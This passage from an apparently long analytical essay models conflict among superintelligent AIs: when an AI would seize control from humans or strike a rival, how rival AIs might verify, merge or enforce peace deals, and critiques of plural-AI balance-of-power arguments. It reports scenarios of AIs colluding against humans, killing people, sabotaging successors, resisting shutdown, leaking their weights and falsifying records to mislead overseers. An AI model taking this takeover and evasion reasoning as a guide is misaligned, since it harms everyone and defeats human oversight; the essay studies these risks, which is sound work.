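If γ is 0.99 and h is 1%, staying is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C. The AI would therefore attack if C, the utility it loses by attacking, were below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, would attack only if C were below about 3.7. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not attack even if C were zero.

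The same formulas apply if h is the chance that a newly built superintelligence destroys the AI. A patient AI would then accept a large loss to remove even a small risk of a rival. However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only 60% of the time, and failure meant shutdown, the largest loss the patient AI would accept would fall from 48.75 to about 9.

Saklakov also considers how people would respond. The table below shows a case in which C is 60, so the AI would rather not attack people who trust it. Each cell gives people's utility first, then the AI's. The 50 and the 39 come from the formulas, and the other numbers are illustrative.

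| | AI cooperates | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the AI | 10, 50 | −100, 39 |
| People try to shut it down first | 2, 0 | −20, 5 |

It is an equilibrium for people to trust the AI and for the AI to cooperate, but it is also an equilibrium for people to attempt a shutdown and for the AI to attack. If the AI expects people to try to shut it down, it does better by fighting, and if people expect it to fight, they do better by moving first. Two sides that both prefer peace can therefore end up fighting out of fear. With these numbers, people should trust the AI only if they are at least 91% sure that it will cooperate. If C were below 48.75, the AI would attack even people who trusted it, and the peaceful equilibrium would disappear.

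Saklakov conjectures that one AI with a motive to seize power could draw all the others into conflict. He also suggests that one of two hostile AIs might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. He does not prove any theorem about several AIs.

If an AI stopped all later ones, it would have no rivals left to negotiate with. Yudkowsky's example of 20 superintelligences dividing the world therefore works only if they appear close together in time, or if the earliest is unable or unwilling to stop the rest.

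### When a rival is catching up

Suppose A is ahead of B. If they fought now, A would win with probability p₁. If A waits, B will catch up and A's chance will fall to p₂. A war destroys a share d of the prize whenever it happens. The prize is worth 1 now and F in the future.

If A attacks now, the winner keeps everything from then on. A can expect:

p₁(1 − d)(1 + F)

If A keeps the peace, B can let it have everything that exists today, which is worth 1. But B cannot credibly offer A most of the future, because B will be strong enough to fight for it by then. B could expect (1 − p₂)(1 − d) from a later war, so it will leave A at most p₂(1 − d) + d, the top of the later bargaining range. To A, peace is worth at most:

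1 + F[p₂(1 − d) + d]

When F is very large, whatever B gives up today hardly matters, and A strikes if:

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − d) > d

The left side is what A loses by letting its odds get worse, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning now and a 50% chance later.

| Share that war destroys | A's expected share if it strikes now | Most that A can keep in a later peace | Result |
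|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 52.5% | A strikes |
| 20% | 76% | 60% | A strikes |
| 40% | 57% | 70% | Peace is possible |

Powell's explanation of war centres on this kind of commitment problem, in which neither side has made a mistake or misjudged the other. If war destroys 5% of the prize and A strikes, B can expect less than 5% of the prize. Both would do better with a permanent split of 92% for A and 8% for B. B would promise this today, but once it caught up, it could get 47.5% by fighting, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

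Even if war would destroy 40% of the prize, A holds back only if it expects to keep at least 57% by waiting. If A waits, B will become as strong as A and may insist on half. If A expects an equal split, it will strike unless war would destroy more than about 47% of the prize.

Solving the inequality for d shows that A strikes, whatever B offers, if d is less than (p₁ − p₂)/(1 + p₁ − p₂). If p₁ is 95% and p₂ is 50%, that limit is 31%. If they differ by ten percentage points, it is 9%. The limit never exceeds 50%, so if a war would destroy more than half of everything, there is always some later division that A would prefer to striking now.

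B can sometimes prevent an attack by offering A what it has today. If waiting would lower A's chance of winning only from 55% to 45%, and war would destroy 5%, A strikes only if the future is worth more than about 11 times the present. A government worried about the next election might accept B's offer, but an AI that plans to use the stars for billions of years would not, because it would value the future far more than the present.

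B can also work out that A is about to strike. Suppose B has a 5% chance of winning if A moves first and a 15% chance if B moves first. A's preventive motive then gives B a preemptive motive to attack at once, although B would much rather wait.

### How much a war would destroy

The result depends on d, and a war between superintelligences might destroy very little of what they care about. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If both AIs want the Sun's energy, and a war would ruin the Earth but leave the winner able to build elsewhere, d could be about that small. A would then strike if waiting reduced its chance of winning by more than one part in two billion.

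A war would also delay the winner. Soares points out that an AI that expands sooner can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. But those galaxies move out of range over billions of years, so a ten-year delay might lose the winner only a few billionths of them.

This weakens the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that war would waste resources all the AIs want. If their strengths were fixed and they agreed on the odds, even a tiny amount of waste would make some deal better than war for all of them. But when war wastes little, the range of such deals is narrow, and a slight shift in power or disagreement about who would win is enough to eliminate it.

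Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would not give up even that much sunlight to keep people alive. If he is right, they would also be willing to sacrifice the Earth for very slightly better odds against a rival. A war in which the AIs lost almost nothing could kill everyone on Earth.

This estimate of d leaves out the possibility that a war destroys both AIs. Each would then lose the whole future, so d is at least as large as the chance of mutual destruction. In the example above, a 31% chance of mutual destruction would restrain A as much as the certain loss of 31% of the stars. A long war across the solar system, in which each side burned resources to keep them from the other, could also make d large. Whether war is wasteful for superintelligences therefore depends mainly on whether a winner would survive, and much less on what happens to the Earth.

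The inequality also assumes that an AI's utility grows in proportion to its resources. A more cautious AI, which values half the universe almost as much as all of it, would rarely strike if it expected an equal split later.

### Why some expect a race to strike first

One sceptic of slow AI takeovers argued that AIs would be a deadly threat to one another long before they could defeat humanity. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils cannot both succeed. Successive versions of the same AI could also be enemies. Suppose developers train an AI to make blue paperclips, then adjust it, and the next version wants red ones. The old version gets nothing if the new one wins. The new version has fewer bugs and better training data, so the old one has to act before its developers replace it.

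The sceptic modelled when an AI should attack using two growth rates. An AI that attacks today has a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and this chance grows every year. The number of rival AIs also grows, and each AI has an equal chance of winning the war that follows. Suppose the AI's chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half. Its overall chance of winning rises from 1% to a peak of nearly 7% in a little under seven years, when victory over humanity becomes certain, so it should wait until then. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance drops to 0.75% after one year and keeps falling, so it should attack immediately, even with only a 1% chance of winning.

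In this model, the AIs that improve most slowly are the most desperate. People would then see many failed attacks before one succeeded, and they would see AIs sabotage their successors or report one another to their developers. An AI might provoke a rival into causing a limited disaster so that frightened governments would restrict new AIs. The sceptic thought such a period was extremely unlikely to look like business as usual. He also expected the number of AIs to grow much faster than their chances of defeating humanity, which reassured him because it makes human survival more likely.

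He also doubted that the AIs could form a lasting alliance against humans, because each would gain by betraying the others first. In his example, each AI has a 50% chance of final victory if both wait and a 20% chance if both attack. If only one attacks, its chance is 51% and its victim's is 10%. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because attacking alone gives an AI a chance one percentage point higher than if both wait. If a surprise attack gave it a 49% chance instead, two AIs that trusted each other could both wait. Some AIs would also need people alive. For example, one that wanted to drug all humans into permanent happiness would have to stop another that planned to kill them.

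The claim that only one goal can win is the weakest part of this argument. As Yudkowsky argues, the paperclip AI and the pencil AI could each take half the universe. The sceptic needs a further reason why they could not keep to such a deal. The shift in power between an old version and a new one is such a reason, because the old version is strongest just before its developers release the new one and cannot hold the new one to a promise.

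Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, described a similar race among AIs that obey people. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd supposes that many people control AIs able to improve themselves. Eventually, somebody tells one of these AIs to hide, improve itself and take over. It builds factories that can copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and uses them to become more intelligent and to invent weapons. It attacks once it has a weapon that will work. Herd's examples of possible attacks include sending drones against rival data centres, faking messages to set off a nuclear war, and making the Sun explode, which an AI might accept if it had already sent ships to other stars.

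Herd's main worry is that the most ruthless owner of an AI would tend to move first and win, because decent people would hesitate to order an attack that might kill millions. The result could be a permanent dictatorship, even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

He links this to Eli Tyre's analysis of what a first strike would require. The weapons must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and it must be possible to develop and use them cheaply or secretly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold, because an attacker can choose among all possible weapons and needs only one that meets them.

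A commenter objected that if whoever attacks first wins, the first group to control such an AI could stop everyone else from building one, so Herd's world with many AIs would never come about. Herd replied that stopping everyone else might be possible but bloody, so the group might delay until it would be even bloodier. After more discussion, he came to expect that the first groups would probably try it anyway. A large advantage for the first attacker therefore makes a lone superintelligence more likely, rather than a long period with many armed rivals.

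People might not notice such a war. One pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, expects its first sign to be the sudden, unexplained failure of very advanced AI systems. If a superintelligence destroyed a rival in its first hour, the attack would look much like a software fault to outsiders.

### What could hold a leader back

Herd thinks the first AI to attack would probably win. But a superintelligence is software, which is easy to copy. If B has hidden ten copies of itself and A has a 99% chance of finding each one, A has about a 90% chance of finding them all. With a hundred copies, this falls to 37%. A surviving copy on a few stolen computers could not fight A openly, but it could wait, and it might release a weapon that B had prepared.

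Nuclear powers deter one another through the threat of retaliation. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger argued that deterrence would also apply to superintelligences. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because spies leaked the secrets of the bomb, which left both countries able to destroy each other. He concludes that many superintelligences would be safer than one, since any that tried to dominate would expect the others to attack it.

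Deterrence between AIs would be less reliable than deterrence between countries. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they have cities and factories that they cannot move. A hundred AIs might each invent new weapons, and an AI running in hidden factories would give its rivals few targets. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked it. Countries can trace a missile to its source, but an AI could send sabotage code through somebody else's computers or disguise its attack as the work of a third party. An attacker could use this to start a war between two rivals, and then have only the survivor to fight.

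Wenger expects the AIs to adapt by staying hidden. He borrows the idea from a trilogy of novels by Liu Cixin, in which civilisations keep silent because stronger ones destroy any that they detect. A hidden superintelligence would gather only enough resources to keep pursuing its goals, and never enough to attract attention. This would be good for people while it lasted, because an AI hidden on human computers would need somebody to keep the power on and could not exploit the Sun's energy without risking detection.

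There is little reason to expect all of them to stay small. Yudkowsky argues that developers will keep building more ambitious AIs because those are more profitable, so superintelligences would not all be easygoing by default. Even an AI that wanted little might build a more energetic successor to get what it wanted. An AI that stays small also risks letting a less cautious one grow past it, the same problem that leads to a preventive strike. Hiding also protects attackers as well as victims, since Herd's attacker begins by disappearing.

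The other AIs could unite against any that grew too fast, but they would have to notice the growth first. People usually gain power by recruiting others, which is hard to do in secret, but an AI can add workers by copying itself and become more capable on the computers it already has.

Secrecy makes a strike less attractive in one respect, because an AI that cannot measure its rival cannot be sure that it is ahead. Suppose A thinks it is equally likely to be ahead, with a 95% chance of winning, or behind, with a 5% chance. Its overall chance of winning is then 50%, and if it expects even odds later as well, it gains nothing by striking now. But if A suspects that B is growing in secret, it will expect its own odds to get worse, and it may strike before it learns whether it is right.

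A and B would go to war even though they agreed about every number in the derivation. Some people expect AIs to know each other's strength so well that the weaker would give way, but that knowledge would not prevent this war, as it would prevent those that begin with bluffs and miscalculations.

The danger may be temporary. Once AIs have sent fast ships towards many different stars, no single strike could reach all of them, and p₁ would fall for everyone. A leader's best chance to strike comes before its rivals leave the solar system. A truce that lasted until then might last much longer, though the final months before the first launch would be especially tense.

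An agreement could also remove the motive to strike altogether if it bound B before B caught up. With war destroying 5% of the prize, any permanent division that gave A between 90.25% and 95.25% would leave both better off than a war now. B's share would reflect its present weakness, however strong it later became. In a discussion of whether AIs would merge on such terms, one doubter asked what would happen if a fair deal, based on strength, gave everything to the leader. If A were certain to win, B could expect nothing from fighting, so A would need to offer it almost nothing.

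B would have a strong reason to stall, since it could demand about half once it caught up. A would therefore have to set a deadline and be ready to attack if B missed it. Superintelligences could negotiate in seconds, while new data centres take months to build, so haggling need not use up much of A's lead. Checking that B had bound itself might take far longer, and B could keep growing in the meantime.

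## What it would take to verify a lasting peace

Before A gives up its chance to attack, it needs to know four things about B:

- B runs the code that it shows to A.
- B has no hidden copies of itself and no hidden weapons.
- Every later version of B will keep the deal.
- B will still keep it when its factories are light years away.

B needs to know the same about A. Countries that distrust each other need similar assurances. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a draft treaty against developing superintelligence, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its parties would recognise that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Yudkowsky gives no figure for the resources superintelligences would need to check each other.

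Countries have verified arms agreements before. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such arrangements have succeeded when inspectors could easily tell the forbidden activity from civilian work, and when that activity was not part of the wider economy. They think a national project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. Two existing superintelligences would meet neither, because the computers that B uses to design solar panels could also design weapons, and B's whole economy would run on them.

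An AI is also much easier to hide than a missile. A network with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a memory card. But running it takes many chips, so plans for policing AI agreements between countries focus on the chips. Inspectors would check that developers describe their work truthfully, that declared data centres run no other large jobs, and that no undeclared data centres exist. The last check is the hardest, and it would be harder still against an opponent that could make its own chips underground.

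### Exchanging source code

B could easily send A its code, since a terabyte crosses a fast link in under two minutes, but the file would not show that B runs that code. The proofs about programs that read each other's code assume that the visible code is the code that runs. B could keep a peaceful network just for inspections, pass A's questions to it, and return its answers. A would learn that B had access to a peaceful network, but would learn little about what controls B's factories.

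A also has to understand what it receives. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* likens AIs that read each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Superintelligences would be better at reading code, but they would also be better at hiding things.

The largest risk is to B's security, since A could run its own copies of B and use them to rehearse an attack. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of a race between American and Chinese AIs, for example, American diplomats offer to prove that China's AI is secretly disloyal if they can have its weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline.

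Some chips already solve part of the problem by letting a distant customer check which program is running without seeing the data. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, covers confidential computing that outsiders can verify, along with secure enclosures for AI hardware. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, which B may have made.

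### Building the hardware together

Tim Freeman, who took part in early online discussions of the problem, proposed that an AI could prove what code it runs by letting its rival watch its replacement being built. The AI, A, and its rival, B, would both monitor a factory as it made a new machine and loaded it with A's declared code. A would then give the machine everything it owned and shut down. B would know what code the machine ran because it had watched from the start.

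A would have to replace every chip it used, which could take months or years. The method's weak point is the factory, since either AI might tamper with the design or the tools. In decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would hide something in it.

Sampling would help against some kinds of tampering. Suppose A supplies 100 chips and B picks 50 at random to take apart. If A has tampered with five, there is only about a 3% chance that B picks none of them. But if A has tampered with all 100 in a way that B cannot see, taking them apart does not help. The AIs could use simpler chips with larger parts, which would be easier to inspect but slower.

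An appendix to *AI 2027* proposes sealing each chip in a box with a monitor that checks whether the chip follows the agreed rules. Each side helps to design the monitors, supervises their installation, and sends inspectors to look for tampering. The AIs in the scenario seem confident that this would work. Each side assumes that the other has a few secret data centres, but these matter less because a data centre with 5% of the computing power does research only about 5% as fast. This is more reassuring about a slow research race than about a single hidden copy of an AI with a weapon ready to use.

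The AI Futures Project, the group behind that forecast, has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan depends on declaring and refitting about 99% of the world's AI computing power. The project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting has not started or is behind schedule.

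Superintelligences could do this engineering much faster than people, but they would still face Friedman's other objection, that even with all the equipment in place, the parties must trust each other's initial declarations of computing power. If B left some chips off its list, A could inspect every listed chip without discovering the missing ones.

### Merging

Two AIs that merge do not have to keep monitoring each other. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AIs to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and deal with each other's secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but lose more to managers and staff who pursue their own interests. AIs could avoid that loss by building a third AI that wants only what they agreed it should want. They would need to check it only while they built it, which Dai thought much easier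 than proving what code an existing AI runs. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

A merger might go as follows:

1. A and B agree on a design for the new AI.
2. They build it at a site that both can watch.
3. They hand over their resources in small steps.
4. They shut down.

If A and B each hand over 1% of their resources at a time, neither is ever more than about 1% ahead of the other, so a cheat gains little by stopping partway. They can reduce the risk further by programming the new AI to serve only A if B fails to hand over its share, and vice versa.

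A simple game shows why this could work. Suppose A and B are playing the prisoner's dilemma, and each can let a machine play on its behalf. A builder they both trust has made the machine to run any program they agree on. They choose one that cooperates if both have handed over control and defects otherwise. If both hand over control, each gets 3. If only A does, the machine defects for A, so B gets at most 1. Without a builder they all trust, however, the AIs must watch the machine being built together, with all the difficulties that involves.

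The shutdown is another weak point, because B could secretly stay on. By then the new AI should own nearly everything, so B would have little to fight with unless it had hidden something from the start. Merging therefore removes the need to check later versions of A and B, but the AIs still have to look for secret copies and weapons before they merge. One hidden copy might be enough if it could sabotage the new AI in its first days.

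Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might use a trusted third party to check the rewriting. As more of them adopted shared goals, only two groups might remain, leaving no third party to check.

The AIs would also need goals they could combine. Trained networks don't contain formulas for their goals that could be averaged, but A and B might find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train a new network to satisfy both. Some defenders of merging add that AIs with easily separable goals would do better than the rest because they could merge. This assumes that such AIs can be about as intelligent as the others, and nobody knows whether they can.

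Human control could also prevent a merger. If A's owners can shut it down or change its goals, B has little reason to merge with A, because those owners could also rewrite the joint AI. Merging would therefore be easiest for AIs that people no longer controlled.

### What a merged AI would pursue

In the simplest agreement, the merged AI maximises a fixed weighted average of the two goals, with weight w on A's utility and 1 − w on B's. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when both parties have the same beliefs, any policy that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off maximises some fixed average of this kind.

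*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that fixed weights are not enough when the parties disagree about the facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer this policy because each expects to win the bet.

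No fixed weights produce it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If it is higher, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. The best policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has seen:

new weight of A : new weight of B = w·P_A(observations) : (1 − w)·P_B(observations)

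Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20, so Alice gets it all. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, giving Alice the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have cut it in half.

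Over a long period, the shift could be extreme. Suppose that A and B merge with equal weights, and that A gives each of 1,000 separate events a 60% chance while B gives each a 50% chance. If 600 of them happen, A's weight becomes about 550 million times B's. The merged AI has then almost stopped working towards B's goal, even though B agreed to the policy and nobody cheated.

B can protect itself by being less certain. If B had started by giving A's forecasts a 10% chance of being right, its weight could never fall below about 9%. An AI that assigned zero probability to what actually happened would lose all its weight.

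Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after one of them loses the bet. The loser would have a strong reason to break a treaty between two separate AIs, but after a complete merger it would no longer exist to object.

The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's starting beliefs and still disagrees, so it does not cover an AI that lies about its beliefs to get better odds. Superintelligences that pooled their evidence might disagree about very little, and if they had exactly the same beliefs, the weights would never change.

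Even then, a fixed average can treat one side badly. Suppose a ton of steel produces 1.01 units of utility for the paperclip AI or 1 unit for the staples AI. With equal weights, the merged AI gets the highest total by making only paperclips. The AIs could avoid this by writing a split of the steel into the merged AI's goals, or they could draw lots for the weights.

### A jointly built enforcer

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each persuades its own country's military to arm against the other country. After both countries have built up new weapons, the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries would replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, that wants both nations to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. The United States replaces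 all the chips that ran Agent-5 while international monitors watch, and China does the same with DeepCent-2's chips.

Consensus-1 actually serves a mixture of the two AIs' goals. It has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The checks that were enough for the AIs were useless to the humans, who could watch the chips being replaced but could not tell what goals the new program had. The scenario is fictional, so it shows how such a deal might work but is not evidence that it would.

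In the scenario's other ending, Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. An enforcer like this could also let A and B keep improving themselves, while refusing to run any version of either that might break the treaty.

A common enforcer could also greatly reduce the amount of checking. If 20 superintelligences each checked every other separately, there would be 190 pairs to police. With an enforcer, each AI would need to check only the enforcer's design, though the enforcer would still have to watch all 20.

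AIs could start by verifying a subagent rather than a whole AI. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit as one example of a credible commitment. A might put such a subagent in charge of its missile factories and keep control of everything else. B would then have to understand only the subagent and not the rest of A, but it would also have to verify that A had no other missile factories.

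A full enforcer would need enough hardware and weapons to defeat either AI, so a flaw in it would be much more dangerous than a flaw in an ordinary inspector. It would also have to improve as A and B did. If each upgrade had a 99.9% chance of preserving the treaty, the treaty would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades.

### Watching each other permanently

AIs that will not merge or accept an enforcer could keep inspectors inside each other's systems. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario close to this. Agent-4, an American AI that fears being shut down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and makes a pact with the Chinese AI Deep-1. To prevent betrayal, they set up something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work together throughout the Chinese company, so each is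 present wherever the other might cheat.

The arrangement covers only that company's computers. Agent-4 later sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world, then publishes them. No inspection inside the company could reveal how many copies were running elsewhere.

In the same scenario, the American government orders Agent-4 and a rival, Elara-3, to examine each other. They get each other's complete memories and records and run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts cannot tell which to believe. If superintelligence A caught B cheating and wanted 18 other AIs to help punish it, A would have to convince those AIs, though not human judges, and B could accuse A in return.

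Permanent inspection takes resources for as long as the peace lasts. Each inspector also learns where the other side's factories and defences are, which would be very useful in a surprise attack. Friedman makes this point about countries, which must trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

### Keeping a deal across light years

If B breaks the deal ten light years away, A cannot learn of it for ten years, and nothing A sends in response can arrive for another ten. If B's factories double every year, they multiply about a millionfold in those twenty years. Limits on local materials would slow this growth, but A's response could still arrive far too late.

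A and B could put a jointly built enforcer on every ship before it left. They would then do all the checking near home, where they could watch each other, and stopping a cheat would not depend on a signal between home and a distant colony arriving in time. Every colony would need its own enforcer. A flaw in the design would be on every ship, and a correction might take centuries to reach them.

AIs from different civilisations could not prepare in this way. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* imagines two star systems a thousand light years apart, each of which may produce a superintelligence. When one is created, it cannot know whether the other already exists and is stronger, so each works out what the other would agree to. They may both adopt an average of their values, which the story calls a "values handshake", or the stronger may leave the weaker its own star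 system. Neither can check anything for a thousand years, so the deal depends entirely on each predicting the other correctly.

Verification would matter less if star systems were easy to defend, because A and B could each keep what they held even if the other cheated. A reader of the story argued that if star systems were easy to ruin and hard to defend, even a much weaker AI could demand about half of everything, because either side could destroy the other. An undetected weapon would then be dangerous at any distance.

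### What the peace may cost

Suppose that A's share of the prize under a deal, s, equals its chance of winning a war, p, and that both sides spend a fraction v of their resources on policing the deal. A gets s(1 − v) from peace and p(1 − d) from war, where d is the share that war destroys. Since s and p are equal, A prefers peace if:

v < d

The same condition holds for B. If A has a 60% chance of winning, war destroys 10% of the prize and policing takes 2%, A gets 58.8% from peace and 54% from war. B gets 39.2% from peace and 36% from war.

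Policing also narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, from d to (d − v)/(1 − v). In this example, the range shrinks from 10% of the prize to about 8.2%. When v reaches d, the range disappears, because keeping a peace that both sides can trust uses up as much of the prize as a war would. This could happen even if the two AIs understood each other perfectly and agreed about the odds.

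If a war would ruin only the Earth, d might be as low as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Policing could then use no more than that fraction of the Sun's output, or about 170,000 terawatts, which is still several thousand times as much power as humanity uses. But the inspectors would have to search a whole solar system, and if the power needed for searching grew with the number of factories, it could easily exceed the limit.

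A merger is much more likely to keep v low enough, because the AIs have to do it only once. If they spent a month's output on building and checking a joint AI that then ran for a billion years, v would be below one part in ten billion, even if their output never grew. Whether the AIs merge or rely on permanent inspection therefore matters most when war is least destructive.

### When cheating pays

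Both sides may prefer peace to war and still be tempted to cheat. Let q be the chance that a secret preparation for attack goes undetected. Suppose that an undetected cheat wins the whole prize, less what the war destroys, and that a cheat who gets caught ends up with nothing. Cheating does not pay if:

s(1 − v) ≥ q(1 − d)

With v at 2% and d at 10%, an AI with half the resources has no reason to cheat if q is below about 54%. For an AI with 5% of the resources, q must be below about 5.4%, because it has less to lose and as much to win. Twenty equal superintelligences would each have 5%, so they would need to catch nearly 95% of all plots to remove the incentive to cheat.

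These limits depend heavily on the punishment. If A catches B preparing an attack but cannot destroy B without heavy losses, the two may fight an ordinary war, which B has some chance of winning. The table compares the two cases, on the assumption that B's chance of winning that war equals its share of the resources.

| Share of the would-be cheat | Highest safe q if a caught cheat gets nothing | Highest safe q if detection leads to an ordinary war |
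|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.09% |

An undetected plot might still fail, especially if the cheat had to defeat 19 other AIs. If only one in four succeeded and a caught cheat got nothing, an AI with 5% of the resources would have no reason to cheat as long as q was below about 22%. More cautious AIs would also be easier to deter. If every undetected plot succeeded but an AI's utility was the square root of its resources, the limit on q would rise from 5.4% to 23% for an AI with a 5% share, and from 54% to 74% for one with half.

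Deterrence is harder to maintain over long periods. An AI that plans to exist for billions of years can wait for the best moment to cheat, so q must stay below the limit even when the inspectors are at their weakest. A new technology that nobody yet knows how to detect could raise q for a few months, which might be long enough to cheat.

The inspectors may also accuse an honest AI. If they did so once in 10,000 years, a peace that lasted a billion years would include 100,000 false accusations. If the AIs destroyed the accused at once, the peace would soon end, so they would need a second check before any punishment. But the second check would give a real cheat time to strike. With a milder punishment, the inspectors would have to catch a larger share of plots to deter cheating.

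## What history suggests, and the case for a balance of power

The inspectors and enforcers described so far would protect AIs from one another. Some of Yudkowsky's critics think similar checks could protect people too. They hope for a world of many AIs in which none can dominate and people keep their property and a say in how things are run. Much of their evidence comes from history, in which rival powers have often restrained each other.

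### Civilisation as a framework

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson make the fullest case for this view in their book *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, starts from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence. No single person knows how to feed a large city, but it gets fed because millions of people trade goods and knowledge. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think this system serves human interests fairly well, since people seldom agree to a deal unless they expect to gain from it. They would rather admit AIs to it gradually than replace it with a single AI whose designers have tried to give it the right goals.

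They compare civilisation to seL4, the core of a secure operating system. seL4 contains none of the specialised knowledge built into the programs that run on it, but it enforces a few simple rules about what each program may request from the others. Within those rules, the programs can pursue different ends. Law and custom set similar rules for people and companies, and the book proposes extending them to AIs.

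The book's main historical example is the US Constitution. Its framers had to create institutions far more powerful than any citizen, but could not guarantee that those institutions would pursue what citizens wanted. They gave each official only as much power as the job required and set the branches of government against one another. They accepted slower government because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding the best possible system.

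But the Constitution did much less for people outside the bargain. It left slavery in place for more than seventy years. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The federal government removed the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died. The branches of government were checking one another throughout, but the Cherokee had no votes in Congress and no army that could enforce the ruling. People living among superintelligences might also have rights that no powerful party had a reason to defend.

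The framework also depends on each member being small. An AI with 5% of the world's power has good reason to uphold rules that restrain the other 95%. The book acknowledges that this reason disappears if one member grows nearly as large as all the rest combined. Eleven AIs with 5% each would reach that point by forming an alliance. The book warns of this danger too, because AIs can make binding commitments and so might "out-cooperate" humans. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, though the book treats it as a risk that good institutions could manage. A single AI might also secretly copy itself until it was too powerful for the rules to restrain.

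One reader of the chapter replied that voluntary interaction "has been great for humans" but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people cannot, but people don't need those things enough to protect them. The reader expected humans to end up in the same position, losing land and influence through steps that the rules allowed. Voluntary trade might not prevent this, because people often agree to deals that harm them, and a superintelligence would be very good at proposing such deals. Preventing such deals would require working out which trades are good for people, which is a large part of the alignment problem the framework was meant to avoid.

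The book answers that animals suffered because no rules of voluntary exchange covered them, whereas people can write such rules before the AIs become powerful. This gives people an advantage over the orangutans, but it does not explain why the AIs would keep the rules once they no longer needed people. The book suggests that people could strengthen their position with new technology, and that AIs might still gain from trading with them. The critic who used the orangutan example points to chess, where a computer now plays better alone than with a human partner.

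### The case for plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, defends a similar position without relying on a detailed design. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts a singleton built by trustworthy people with a plural world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. The singleton is safe only if its design is nearly perfect. The plural world would have accidents and crimes, but no single failure would be final. Naam thinks plural societies have proved more resilient and freer, and that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different.

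Naam's background helps explain the emphasis. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) writes that he was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up on family stories of a government that routinely lied. He also worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, and he thinks AI is less prone to monopoly than operating systems were, because customers can easily switch models. He wants developers to use their AIs to check one another's.

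Some leading developers say they agree. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would rather see a trillion slightly superhuman AIs join society than one vastly superhuman AI, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). He reasoned that people in a society keep each other in check. But a trillion AIs might all be copies of five or six models. If the copies of one model shared a goal and worked together, they would count as one power in the balance, however many there were.

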